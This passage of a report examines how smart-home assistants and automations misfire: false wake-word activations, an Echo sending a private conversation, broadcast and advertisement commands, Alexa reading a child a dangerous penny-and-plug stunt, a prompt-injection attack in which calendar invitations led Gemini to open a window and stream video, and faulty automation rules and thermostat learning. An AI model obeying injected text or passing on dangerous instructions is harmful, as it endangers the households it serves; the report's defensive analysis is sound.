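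In the American tests, a Harman Kardon speaker with Microsoft's Cortana woke by mistake on 54 distinct occasions, an older Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" on 53 and Apple's HomePod on 51. Each device averaged about two mistaken activations every five hours of television. The study's headline figure of 0.95 an hour is higher because it covers only the "Echo" speaker during *Riverdale*. Press reports from February 2020 used preliminary results, which Dubois and colleagues replaced after improving their analysis.

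Half of the false activations ended within about four or five seconds. On the HomePod, one in ten lasted 10 seconds or longer, enough to catch a sentence or two of private conversation. The logs closely matched the camera footage, but in four cases a speaker lit up and the log had no record of it. In three of those cases, the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio.

Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 smart speakers with television, news broadcasts and recordings used to train speech recognition software. They attached light sensors to the speakers, played each 24-hour sample twice and replayed every suspicious passage ten times. Two people then checked that nobody had said the wake word or a closely related word such as "computerized". The table gives the results for 312 hours of English audio.

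| Wake word | False activations | Per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana / Hey Cortana | 197 | 63 |
| Alexa | 99 | 32 |
| Computer | 77 | 25 |
| Amazon | 57 | 18 |
| Echo | 43 | 14 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 16 | 5 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 3 |

The studies disagree sharply about the HomePod. Dubois and colleagues found it among the worst speakers, while Schönherr and colleagues found it the best of these. Different counting methods may explain part of the gap. Schönherr and colleagues kept only passages that woke the speaker again on replay, while Dubois and colleagues counted every activation, most of which recurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs. When a sound scores close to the threshold, small differences in noise can change whether the speaker wakes. Software versions, rooms and recordings also differed, so neither set of figures gives a rate for an ordinary home.

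Some errors are easy to understand. "A lesson" woke Alexa, and "a city" woke Siri. To predict such confusions, Schönherr and colleagues measured the distance between a word and the wake word as

L = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of speech sounds that one must substitute, delete and insert to turn one word into the other, and N is the total number of sounds. The weights s, d and i reflect how much each kind of change matters to a recogniser. In the best version, the cost also depended on the particular sound. The team played 50,000 English words in synthetic voices, and 32 of the 100 words closest to "Computer" woke the speaker. A manufacturer could run such a test before choosing a wake word, and repeat it for every language. German weather forecasts often contain "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), which is easily confused with "Amazon". The researchers recommend wake words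 of two words, which are usually further from everyday speech.

Other errors had no obvious explanation. Dubois and colleagues often failed to wake a speaker by reading aloud the subtitles that had seemed to trigger it, which suggests that the actor's voice, the music and the room all contributed. Foreign or slurred speech seemed to raise the risk. The speakers also missed real wake words. "Computer" appeared 60 times in the subtitles and woke a speaker only 12 times, though the software may have been designed to ignore the word in the middle of a sentence.

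Voicebot's *voice assistants very prone to accidentally waking up and recording long audio* (2020) describes a late-2018 survey in which nearly half of owners said they accidentally woke their assistant at least once a week, and 28.5 per cent said it happened daily. These figures exclude activations that nobody noticed.

The two 2020 experiments still appear to be the latest public counts per hour of speech. The Samsung data are newer, but they cover a selected set of interactions and give no such rate. The problem has not disappeared. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* that Google released a fix in October 2026 for home devices running Gemini, its language-model assistant. The devices had been saying "sorry, I didn't understand" when nobody had spoken to them. Schenck does not say whether Google stopped the devices from waking or only from apologising.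 If it removed only the apology, people in the room would lose a sign that the assistant had been listening.

### The Portland recording

The Portland family whose Echo sent a private conversation to one of the husband's employees learned of it in May 2018. The couple had been talking about hardwood floors. Amazon's statement to KIRO 7 describes four mishearings:

1. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the Echo woke up.
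2. The software interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message.
3. The Echo asked aloud, "To whom?", and the software matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list.
4. The Echo read out the name and asked whether it was right. The software took something in the conversation for the answer "right", and the message went out.

WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation*, an NPR report, counts "at least five" mistaken commands but does not list them. It also mentions a North Carolina man who said his Echo sent 20 seconds of his conversation to his insurance agent in 2017.

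The wife, Danielle, told KIRO 7 that the Echo had given no audible warning. According to Amazon, it asked two questions aloud. Both accounts could be true if the volume was low or the couple were in another part of the house, since they had Amazon devices in every room. Someone could check the logs to see whether the Echo played the questions, but not whether anybody heard them.

### Why the spoken confirmation failed

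Amazon had designed the exchange with two chances to stop a mistaken message. These would have worked well for someone who had asked to send a message and heard the wrong name. But the people in Portland did not know they were being asked anything, so they had no reason to say no. They kept talking, and the software searched the same background conversation that had falsely activated it for an answer and found a confirmation there.

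A confirmation is useful only if the answer is much likelier when the request is genuine than when it is false. Let R be the number of times likelier. Hearing "right" multiplies the odds that somebody really wanted to send a message by R. Suppose a genuine user's "right" is recognised 95 per cent of the time, and background talk produces an apparent "right" 20 per cent of the time. Then

R = 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75

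which is weak evidence for sending a private recording. "Right" is an especially poor choice of password because people say it constantly in conversation. Now suppose that the Echo required a tap on the owner's phone instead, and that an accidental tap followed only one false request in 10,000. If genuine users tapped 95 per cent of the time, R would be 9,500. The tap is better evidence because background talk cannot produce it.

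The extra step is inconvenient because people buy voice assistants to keep their hands free, and some owners cannot easily use a phone. A vendor could require it only for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a recording or unlocking a door, and let anyone set a kitchen timer by voice. It could also hold a message for a minute and display a cancel button, although people who don't know about the message won't look for the button.

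Amazon said it was evaluating ways to make such a case even less likely, and offered to disable the communication features on Danielle's devices so she could keep using their other features. Disabling them would have removed the dangerous action from her home without any improvement in speech recognition.

### Four mishearings across 50 million devices

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, agreed with Amazon that such a glitch was unlikely, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon* (2018). But a glitch that is extremely rare for each owner can still happen somewhere every week.

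The following example uses assumed figures throughout. A device judges 57,600 one-second windows a day, and each has a 10⁻⁵ chance of passing both the detector and the server's check when nobody has said the wake word. The device therefore wakes wrongly

57,600 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.6 times a day.

After a false activation, let the chance that the software finds a request to send a message be 10⁻⁶. Let the chance that it then finds a name be 0.1, and the chance that it finds a "right" 0.2. If each chance is unaffected by what happened before, the whole chain occurs

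0.576 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 1.15 × 10⁻⁸ times per device per day.

A single household would see it about once every 240,000 years. A company that tested 1,000 devices in ordinary homes for a year would have a 0.4 per cent chance of seeing it. With 50 million devices in use, it would happen about four times a week. That number of devices is plausible, since Amazon reported in 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa.

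The estimate of 0.6 false activations a day is also reasonable. Schönherr and colleagues found about 32 per 100 hours for "Alexa", and the server repeated the speaker's error in roughly half the cases. Four hours of similar speech a day would therefore produce about 0.6 false activations that the server failed to catch. This may still be too high for a typical home, because a device with that rate would wake wrongly nearly every week, and only about half of the owners in the survey reported this. The chances assumed for the later steps are not based on any measurements. Four chains a week would mean about 200 a year, while press reports describe only a couple of cases. Most recipients might delete a strange message without calling a television station, or the assumed chances might be too high.

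Multiplying the chances also assumes that the errors are independent, which tends to make the result too low. All four steps work on the same conversation in the same room, so a television, an accent or a distant microphone that makes speech hard to recognise at one step probably does so at the next. For several wake words, for example, the server's check accepted about half of the sounds that had wrongly triggered the speaker. If it accepted that share of ordinary speech, the speaker would wake constantly. The steps do not always share errors, however. Microsoft's server rejected all but 8 of the 197 sounds that had wrongly triggered Cortana.

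Now suppose that one false activation in 100 happens during talk that is especially easy to misinterpret. In that talk, the chance of an apparent message request is 5 × 10⁻⁵, the chance of a name is 0.5 and the chance of a "right" is 0.8. The chances in all other talk are slightly lower than before, so the overall averages remain 10⁻⁶, 0.1 and 0.2. The chain now occurs about 42 times a week instead of four, and nearly all cases come from that 1 per cent of activations. An engineer who measured each step separately would find the same error rates as before and miss the tenfold increase.

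Requiring a tap instead of a spoken "right" would make the failure rarer in both versions. With the one-in-10,000 chance of an accidental tap, it would occur across the whole fleet about once every nine and a half years if the errors are independent and about once every three years if they are correlated. The second figure assumes that a confusing conversation does not make anyone more likely to touch the phone.

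### Settlements over accidental recordings

False activations have also led to lawsuits, mostly about recordings that stayed with the companies and their contractors. In the summer of 2019, news reports that employees were listening to customers' recordings caused an uproar, and many companies paused the practice. Owners sued Apple and Google the same year.

Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action over Siri. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 22 September 2025 in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025). It covers US owners and purchasers of Siri devices whose private communications were obtained by Apple or reached third parties through "an unintended Siri activation" between September 2014 and the end of 2024. Claimants could receive at most $20 per device for up to five devices, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved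 by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* (2025). Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019. Courthouse News reported that Apple did not acknowledge any wrongdoing.

Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle a class action over "False Accepts", which the court's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2026) defines as cases in which a device sends audio to Google because it detected a wake word that nobody had spoken. The plaintiffs alleged that Google used such recordings to improve its speech recognition and disclosed some of them. Google denies the allegations, and according to the notice, the court has not decided who is right. The settlement also covers members of a user's household, who may not have chosen to have an assistant in the room.

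The judge gave final approval to the settlement on 13 October 2026. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people had filed claims. People who bought Google's devices can expect roughly $18 to $56, while those who claim only for a recording or disclosure can expect about $2 to $10. The payments differ because the formula gives four points for each device purchased, up to three devices, but only one point for the loss of privacy, however many conversations the assistant recorded.

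## Commands from television, advertisements and web pages

An assistant can also hear or read every word correctly and still do the wrong thing if the words come from someone with no right to direct it. Television presenters, advertisers and strangers who edit web pages have all influenced devices in other people's homes. Better speech recognition would not solve this problem, because the device would still understand commands spoken on television.

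### Instructions and content in one channel

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions a system is meant to follow. A smart speaker's principals are mainly its owner and the other members of the household. The microphone that picks up their commands also picks up films, news broadcasts and children's games. Nothing in the sound shows who has authority. The words "Order me a dollhouse" are the same whether the owner is making a request or a presenter is quoting somebody.

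An old wall thermostat largely avoids this confusion. Its dial can only change the setting, and whoever turns it must be standing in the house, which is rough evidence that they are allowed to. A microphone picks up other sounds as well as commands, and the person speaking may not be in the house.

Written text causes similar problems. When an assistant looks something up on the web, the text it finds may include facts, jokes, warnings and orders. Whether it should repeat, act on or ignore a passage depends on who wrote it and what the surrounding text says, but an assistant that extracts a short answer may discard that information.

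### The dollhouse orders of January 2017

The well-known dollhouse story combines a child's order in Dallas with a San Diego broadcast that reportedly set off viewers' Echoes. The evidence for the child's order is much stronger.

On Christmas night 2016, six-year-old Brooke Neitzel mistakenly ordered a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies while playing with her family's new Echo Dot, a small smart speaker. Her mother, Megan, had not yet set the parental controls, according to NBC DFW's *6-Year-Old Orders Dollhouse, Cookies on Amazon Echo*. Megan tried to cancel the $162 order, but Amazon had already processed it. In WEIS Radio's *Six-Year-Old Mistakenly Orders $162 Worth of Treats While Chatting With Amazon Echo*, she recalled that the cookies and the dollhouse, in a box "about as big as Brooke", arrived the next day.

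Accounts of what Brooke said differ. She told NBC DFW that she had asked Alexa to "order" the dollhouse and cookies. In the log that her mother showed reporters, Brooke asks Alexa to play dollhouse with her and get her one. The fact-checking site Snopes noticed that the log also seemed to show Alexa replying that it couldn't find an answer. When Snopes tried the logged words and several variants on two devices, only the word "order" seemed to start a purchase, and Alexa then asked for a spoken "yes" for each item. According to Adweek, Amazon thought the story was probably untrue because Brooke would have had to place two orders and confirm both by mistake.

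That argument is weaker than it looks, because a child who wants a dollhouse would say "yes" deliberately. Her spoken confirmation shows that she wants the item, but not that she may spend her parents' money. This is a guess, but Brooke may have made the logged request first and then tried again with the word "order", which would reconcile her account with the log.

On Thursday 5 January, after a report about Brooke on the San Diego station CW6, the presenter Jim Patton said, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse'." The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017) quotes him correctly, but its headline turns the remark into a direct command. The station said that many viewers had complained of Echoes trying to order dollhouses. Fortune (2017) mentions only a handful of reports, and Patton himself did not think any purchase had gone through.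 Snopes could not find a single viewer who had received an unwanted dollhouse. Some Echoes probably woke up, and a few may have started an order, but there is no documented purchase.

In a similar, earlier case, a 2014 Xbox advertisement turned on many viewers' consoles when the actor Aaron Paul said "Xbox On", according to the BBC's *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment*.

A broadcast can make the final confirmation fail in many homes at once. Suppose a presenter's remark starts an order on 500 Echoes, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the next few seconds of speech contain an apparent "yes". If each household were having its own conversation, about 10 would order a dollhouse. But all 500 devices pick up the same programme, so usually none orders anything, and about one time in 50 nearly all do. The average is still 10 orders per broadcast, but a company could study dozens of broadcasts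 without seeing one that causes mass orders.

### How Amazon recognises broadcasts

Amazon responded to the dollhouse story by advising customers to say "no" when Alexa asks for confirmation, turn off voice purchasing, or require a code. It had been working on the problem of broadcast commands since before it launched the Echo, and a patent from September 2014 describes ways to filter out commands in programmes with large audiences.

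One method uses acoustic fingerprints, compact descriptions of a recording that allow software to recognise it. In *Audio Fingerprinting*, Amazon asks companies to submit the final audio of an advertisement at least 12 business days before it airs on television. An advertisement cannot begin with "Alexa", because the method needs three seconds of distinctive sound on each side of the word.

Amazon can't prepare for a comedian's joke or a presenter's remark, so it makes those fingerprints on the spot. When many Echoes wake at once and send the same audio, software on Amazon's servers detects the match and stops further devices from responding. Language Log's *Alexa disguises her name?* quotes a February 2018 post in which Amazon said this silenced "as many as 80 to 90 percent of devices". If a million Echoes heard the broadcast, at least 100,000 would still respond.

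A broadcaster could also mark the sound itself. Around 2017, a Reddit user reported that sound between 3,000 and 6,000 hertz was weakened in Amazon's advertisements, and that his Echo ignored a recording of "Alexa" that he had filtered similarly. Weakening those frequencies could serve as a "do not respond" label, but only cooperative broadcasters would do it. Language Log found no sign of this weakening in Amazon's 2018 Super Bowl commercial.

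Fingerprinting prevents many unwanted responses by identifying particular recordings, but it doesn't remove their cause. An Echo that hears an unfamiliar recording still cannot tell whether the speaker has authority to give it commands. The second method, which looks for matching audio from other devices, would miss a recording played in only one house. Amazon also has no reliable way to stop an advertisement playing on an Echo from waking that Echo, so it recommends that advertisers say "just ask" instead of "Alexa".

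### The Burger King advertisement of April 2017

On 12 April 2017, Burger King released a 15-second television advertisement that deliberately triggered viewers' Google Home speakers. An actor said, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?", and speakers within earshot read out the first line of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper.

Whoever had last edited the article therefore determined the answer to the advertisement's question. Before the campaign, a user called "Fermachado123" had rewritten the first line as a glowing description of the burger. The name resembles that of Fernando Machado, a senior Burger King marketing executive, but the company neither confirmed nor denied that he was responsible, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Once the advertisement attracted attention, other users changed the line to call the burger "cancer-causing" and list cyanide among its ingredients.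 An edit could reach Google's speakers within minutes, so some households may have heard these versions.

About three hours after the launch, the advertisement stopped working. The speakers still lit up when it played but didn't respond, though they did answer owners who asked about the Whopper themselves. This suggests that Google had blocked the recording but not the question. That night, Burger King broadcast versions with altered audio during two late-night shows, and said that these "100% triggered" the speakers.

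Google had blocked only one recording, and the fix lasted only until the evening. Blocking a known recording works reasonably well against a presenter's careless remark, because nobody is trying to get round the block. Burger King, however, could see that its first version had failed and make another. Wikipedia also locked the article, which stopped hostile edits to that page but not to the millions of others that an assistant might read aloud.

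### The coin and the plug

In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl stuck indoors in bad weather was doing physical challenges from a teacher's YouTube videos when she asked Alexa for another. Alexa told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs, which could have electrocuted her or started a fire. Nobody was hurt. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, described the incident on Twitter and wrote that her daughter was "too smart to do something like that".

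The penny stunt that Alexa suggested to a child was already notorious. The Massachusetts state fire marshal, Ostroskey (2020), had warned fire departments about it almost two years earlier in *Viral Teen Video Resulting in Fire Incidents*. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021), Alexa found its answer in an online article that warned against the stunt. Fatherly's *Alexa Told A Kid To Stick A Penny in a Live Plug* quotes more of that article, which says "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!" soon after the sentence that Alexa read out.

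The software separated a description of the stunt from the warning attached to it. The girl did nothing wrong by asking her question, and the article's author had not tried to direct anyone's speaker. Blocking disreputable websites would not reliably prevent this failure, because a good safety notice must also describe the danger. The fire marshal's advisory describes how people perform the stunt in much the same terms, so an assistant that extracted one sentence from it could have given equally dangerous advice.

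Amazon said it "took swift action to fix" the error, and Livdahl thought it was fixed by late Monday, the day after her first tweet. Amazon did not explain the fix. It may have blocked one answer or one page, which would not deal with the cause. Or it may have changed how Alexa chooses and shortens web results, which would deal with the cause but still need testing on other dangerous requests.

### Purchase codes and voice recognition

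Vendors can also check who is speaking before a device does anything costly or private. Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* explains that owners can require a four-digit code for purchases. A television programme that starts an order is very unlikely to follow it with the right four digits, whereas "yes" is common in ordinary talk.

The purchase code is weaker against people in the same house. The owner has to say it aloud, and a six-year-old who hears it once may remember it. The Alexa app also displays it in plain text, according to an older How-To Geek guide. Saying the code takes about four minutes a year, assuming 50 orders at five seconds each. Remembering it and keeping the children from hearing it is a greater nuisance. Alexa can skip the code for a voice it recognises, according to iDownloadBlog, which is more convenient but makes the protection depend on voice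 recognition.

Amazon also offers a setting that accepts purchases only from recognised voices. Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* notes that the setting does not cover digital purchases such as Kindle books and Prime videos, so a child could still run up a bill. Using voice recognition also means giving up some privacy. In March 2025, Amazon withdrew an option that had kept some owners' recordings off its servers. According to BGR, it moved those who took no action to a setting under which its servers delete recordings after processing them, and voice recognition no longer works for these owners.

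The table compares the options for someone who mainly wants to prevent unwanted orders.

| Safeguard | Order from a television | Order from a child in the house | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken "yes" | Usually stops it | Does not stop a child who wants the item | A few seconds |
| Four-digit code | Almost always stops it | Stops it until the child learns the code | Remembering the code and saying it in private |
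| Recognised voices only | Should stop an unfamiliar voice, except for digital purchases | Should stop it, with the same exception | Setting up each voice and sharing voice data |
| Voice purchasing off | Stops it | Stops it | Ordering by phone or computer |

Google introduced voice recognition on 20 April 2017, eight days after Burger King's advertisement. *Tomato, tomahto. Google Home now supports multiple users* (Hamel, 2017) presented it as a way for up to six people to get their own playlists, calendars and traffic reports, not as a remedy for such advertisements. Google advised against relying on it for security, according to MacRumors (2017), and Marketing Dive noted that it would not prevent another brand from repeating Burger King's trick.

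If the speaker does not recognise a voice, it treats the request as a guest's and still answers, but withholds the owner's personal information. An advertisement could therefore still ask about the Whopper, because the answer needs no personal information. That information is not fully protected either. Google warns that someone whose voice resembles the owner's may be able to send email or view the calendar.

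### Prompt injection through a calendar invitation

Checking the speaker's voice does not stop an unauthorised instruction in a document that the owner asked the assistant to read. Prompt injection is text in such material that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed that text in calendar invitations could lead Google's Gemini to operate connected devices in a home, including lights and a window. In another attack in the paper, text in an email led to a video stream of the user.

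An attacker using this method can target a particular victim without being within earshot. The attack can also do more harm than an unwanted Wikipedia reading, because an open window can let in burglars and, in winter, cold air. The experiments showed that such attacks were possible against an assistant already in public use, but didn't measure how often criminals had tried them.

The underlying difficulty is that a language model typically receives the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents as one long text. Software can label each part, and developers can train the model to give the user's words priority. But the labels are part of the same text, and training makes the right response more likely without guaranteeing it.

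Database programmers largely solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never carries out anything in the data. Doing the same for an assistant is hard because users sometimes want it to follow instructions in a document, such as when they ask for help with a recipe or a boiler manual. The assistant has to treat "turn the heating off for ten minutes" as a useful step when it appears in the manual and as an intrusion when it appears in a stranger's invitation.

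Filters that look for malicious text can reduce the risk, but a persistent attacker can wear them down. Suppose that a filter catches 99 per cent of attacks, and that each new version of an attack has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 200 versions succeeds is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87 per cent. An attacker who can rehearse on an account of their own may need to send the victim only the version that worked. A low error rate on ordinary messages therefore says little about safety against an opponent, as Google found when Burger King changed its audio.

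A stronger defence limits what the assistant can do after it has read text from outside the household. An ordinary program, separate from the language model, could require a tap on the owner's phone, as suggested earlier for the Echo's messages, before opening a window or unlocking a door. Even an invitation that completely misled the model could not change that program's rule. The drawback is that an owner who asks the assistant to check the calendar and warm the house before the family returns would also have to approve the change by hand. The approval request also has to name the action, such as "Open the bedroom window", because people who see a vague message many times a day soon approve it without thinking.

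Restrictions on controlling devices do not cover what an assistant tells people. Alexa needed no permission to describe the coin stunt because it was only speaking. An assistant that can't open a window until the owner taps to confirm could still read out a false telephone number for the owner's bank that a stranger had put in an invitation.

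## Automation rules and learned schedules that misread a household

Household automation can also go wrong when every instruction comes from an authorized person, because the software receives only part of what that person wants. Owners who write rules for their devices leave out exceptions that seem too obvious to mention. A thermostat that learns a schedule from the temperatures people choose doesn't receive their reasons for choosing them.

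### Two sensible rules and an open window

A trigger-action rule is a user-written rule of the form "if this happens, do that". Services such as IFTTT, Samsung SmartThings and Home Assistant let people without programming experience create these rules. Many of these services also allow conditions, as in "if A happens while B is true, do C".

Suppose a family has two rules. They wrote the first in a hot summer: if it is above 25 °C indoors, open the window. They added the second in winter for their tropical plants: if everyone leaves, turn the heating up. The new setpoint is 25 °C, and the thermostat has a half-degree band like the one described earlier, so the heating runs until the room reaches 25.5 °C. On a January morning, this happens:

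1. The last person leaves, and the second rule turns up the heating.
2. The room passes 25 °C, and the first rule opens the window.
3. Freezing air comes in, the room cools, and the thermostat keeps the heating on.
4. No rule closes the window, so it stays open until somebody comes home.

The plants by the window may die of cold, and a burglar could climb in through the open window. Each rule worked exactly as the family had specified. Neither refers to the other's device, because the two rules interact through the air in the room. The family could read both rules and miss the problem unless they remembered that heating raises the temperature that controls the window. The conflict is a latent fault, since the rules might also run together for months without trouble.

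The family could add "while somebody is at home" to the first rule. That would keep the window shut in January, but also on a hot July afternoon when only the dog is home.

To find such conflicts in advance, the family would have to consider every pair of rules. Each of n rules can combine with n − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

Five automation rules form 10 pairs, and 20 rules form 190. Adding a twenty-first rule creates another 20 pairs. Assuming each pair has an independent 1 in 100 chance of conflicting, a home with five rules has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one conflict, and a home with 20 rules has about an 85 per cent chance. Some problems arise only when three rules interact, and 20 rules contain 1,140 sets of three.

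### Events and states

A single rule can also be ambiguous, because "if" can refer to an event or a state. An event, such as rain starting, happens at a particular moment, while a state, such as rain falling, lasts for a while. What a device does depends on which meaning it follows.

Software can treat rain in the rule "if it rains, close the skylight" as either an event or a state. If it treats rain as an event, it closes the skylight only when the sensor changes from dry to wet. If someone opens the skylight ten minutes later, while it is still raining, the rule does not run again and the floor gets wet. If the software treats rain as a state and checks it repeatedly, it will close the skylight again, even if the person opened it to let out smoke from a burnt dinner.

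Rules that combine triggers are harder to get right. "If it starts to rain and everyone leaves" joins two events that almost never happen at the same instant. "If it starts to rain while nobody is home" works, but it does not run when the family leaves after the rain has started, even if the skylight is open. Covering both cases takes two rules, one that runs when the rain starts and one that runs when the last person leaves. Most automations need only one trigger. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023) cites an analysis of 1,590 smart-home programs in which 77.9 per cent needed only one trigger and one action, while 16.9 per cent needed several triggers.

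In *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, Huang and Cakmak (2015) ran two user studies on the distinction. People interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when they wrote rules for a given purpose. Huang and Cakmak also distinguish actions that are over at once, such as sending a message, from actions that begin something that continues, such as turning on a light. If a rule turns on the porch light when it rains, some people will expect the light to go off when the rain stops, even though no rule turns it off.

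Non-programmers often confuse events with states. One obvious remedy is to write "when" for events and "while" for states. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025) investigates which clues in the wording help people tell the two apart.

### How people read faulty rules

*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) identifies ten classes of bug, related to the order of events, timing, and mistaken expectations. In an online study, 153 people read ready-made rules, half of which contained a bug, and predicted what the devices would do. For most of the ten classes, a bug made it harder to predict the behaviour correctly.

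So an owner who reads through a faulty rule may find nothing wrong with it. However, the participants were reading other people's rules and had never lived with the results. An owner knows what the rule was for and may notice the wet floor.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, came closer to that situation. They gave 30 people a simulated three-dimensional house whose rules were nearly right. In each of five tasks, participants had to experience a fault, find its cause and repair the rules. In one task, rules meant to keep a room bright sometimes opened the shades while people were asleep. Ten of the 30 participants had only a screen for editing rules to help them.

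Those ten people misunderstood the parts of a rule in 21 of their 50 sessions, and failed in all 21. Some thought that "if brightness goes below level 3" applied for as long as the room stayed dark, but it applies only at the moment brightness drops below that level. Others made the opposite mistake, adding "while the clock is 10 p.m." to a rule and expecting it to run at ten as well. This kept the rule from running at almost any other time. One participant wrote a rule to arm the alarm at 11 p.m. while the gate was closed, and thought it would also close the gate.

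Each rule runs independently, but in seven sessions people misunderstood how rules relate to each other. Some thought a rule to close the blind at 10 p.m. would stop another rule from opening it later that night.

Participants with programming experience did somewhat better overall, but they made up six of the seven people who gave up on a garage door task because they wanted a loop that would keep checking a sensor. Trigger-action rules do not offer loops, but a simple rule would have worked, such as "if the sensor stops detecting something, close the door."

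### Programs that check and repair rules

Zhang and colleagues gave the other 20 participants software that suggested repairs. In one version, people marked on a timeline when a device had done something wrong. In the other, the software inferred this from their corrections, such as closing a shade just after it had opened automatically. The table compares the three groups, each with 50 sessions.

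| Help given | Sessions with confusion about the parts of a rule | Of those, solved | Sessions or cases of misreading | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 0 | 1 | 4 min 54 s |
| Repairs based on marked errors | 23 | 14 | 28 | 10 min 57 s |
| Repairs based on corrections | 20 | 12 | 18 | 5 min 57 s |

The software helped people who did not fully understand the rules, but they could misread the suggested repairs, which they had not written themselves. In 10 of the 100 assisted sessions, participants rejected every correct repair. The version based on corrections helped little when nobody was there to correct an error as it happened, such as when a door stood open all night and was only noticed in the morning.

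Other programs look for faults before anything goes wrong. Nandi and Ernst (2016) built TrigGen, which analyses a rule's actions to determine what triggers it needs. It would detect, for example, that a rule closing the skylight only when rain starts also needs to run when the family leaves in the rain. They tested it on 96 user-written rules for openHAB, an open-source home automation system, and found that 80 per cent had too few triggers. These rules could fail, but some of their owners may never have encountered the circumstances that would expose the fault.

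TrigGen detects only missing triggers. It would not flag the family's window and heating rules, because each has the trigger it needs and the problem comes from their combination. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) describes EUDebug, a tool that analyzes the whole set of rules and lets the owner simulate them step by step. In an exploratory study with 15 people, it helped participants identify and understand problems. Any such tool could catch the open window only if it also encoded the fact that heating warms the air.

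Even a complete model of a house would not show what its owner wants. McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, surveyed 447 people and found that they did not necessarily object to the patterns that checking tools flag as faults. Heating a room with the window open is usually wasteful, but someone airing a sickroom may want to do it. Participants also tried to write policies stating how the home should behave, such as "the window must never be open when nobody is home". More than 90 per cent wrote a suitable policy for some scenarios, but nobody did for others.

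### How a thermostat learns a schedule

A learning thermostat spares its owner the trouble of writing rules. The first Nest, released in 2011, recorded when people changed the temperature and produced a schedule after about a week, which it went on revising. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, note that the manufacturer did not publish the details of its method, but a simple formula illustrates the difficulty. For each time of day, let

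new setpoint = old setpoint + α × (chosen temperature − old setpoint)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much one adjustment counts. If α is 1, the thermostat simply copies the latest choice. Several of Yang and Newman's participants thought that their Nests did little more than this.

Suppose a family cools its house to 25 °C on summer evenings. A guest who dislikes heat stays for five days, and each evening somebody sets the thermostat to 21 °C. The table shows the schedule when the guest leaves and how many days of the same daily adjustment the thermostat needs to cover 90 per cent of a lasting change, such as a shift of several degrees in the family's own preference. The temperatures and values of α are assumptions.

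| α | Evening setpoint after the visit | Days to cover 90% of a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24.1 °C | 45 |
| 0.3 | 21.7 °C | 7 |
| 1 | 21.0 °C | 1 |

With a low α, a guest's settings barely affect the schedule, but the family has to correct the thermostat for a month and a half after a real change. With a high α, the thermostat adapts quickly to a real change but also to a guest. No value solves the problem, because the thermostat receives the same number, 21, whether a guest is staying for the week or the family has changed its preference permanently.

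Yang and Newman describe a man who turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter when she was visiting. His Nest thermostat added the change to its schedule. He had been content with the thermostat in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it. He complained that it followed the clock, and "we don't live by the clock".

Irregular hours cause a similar failure. If somebody comes home at 3 p.m. on half of their working days and at 11 p.m. on the rest, the average is 7 p.m., which is four hours wrong every time. Several users can defeat the formula as well. Suppose two people set the thermostat to 18 and 24 °C on alternate evenings. With an α of 0.3, the schedule ends up moving between about 20.5 and 21.5 °C, which neither of them chose. (Who should control the temperature in such a house is a separate question.)

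The Nest also tried to detect when people were out. If its sensor picked up no movement for about two hours, it changed to an energy-saving temperature. One man working at home noticed that the room was hot and found that it had reached about 80 °F. He switched the feature off, but still walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. A longer wait would have disturbed him less but cooled an empty house for longer. Four of the ten households that kept diaries for Yang and Newman had wasted energy because the feature failed to turn on.

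The study covered 23 people in 19 households, and 18 of the 19 main users were men. They tended to be well off and keen on technology, so they were probably more willing than most people to tolerate a complicated device. Nine participants said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and many of those kept regular schedules. Eight thought the learning worked badly. Most were still satisfied overall, because they found the Nest far easier to use than their old thermostats.

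Some owners changed their behaviour to suit the software. One had adjusted the temperature constantly in the first week because it was fun, and the thermostat learned a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than three changes a day. Yang and Newman propose letting people mark an adjustment as an exception that the thermostat should not learn. This would have solved the problem with the pregnant guest, and it is simple to build. But people don't always know at the time that a change is exceptional, and they may not want to label it later.

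### A survey of 72 owners

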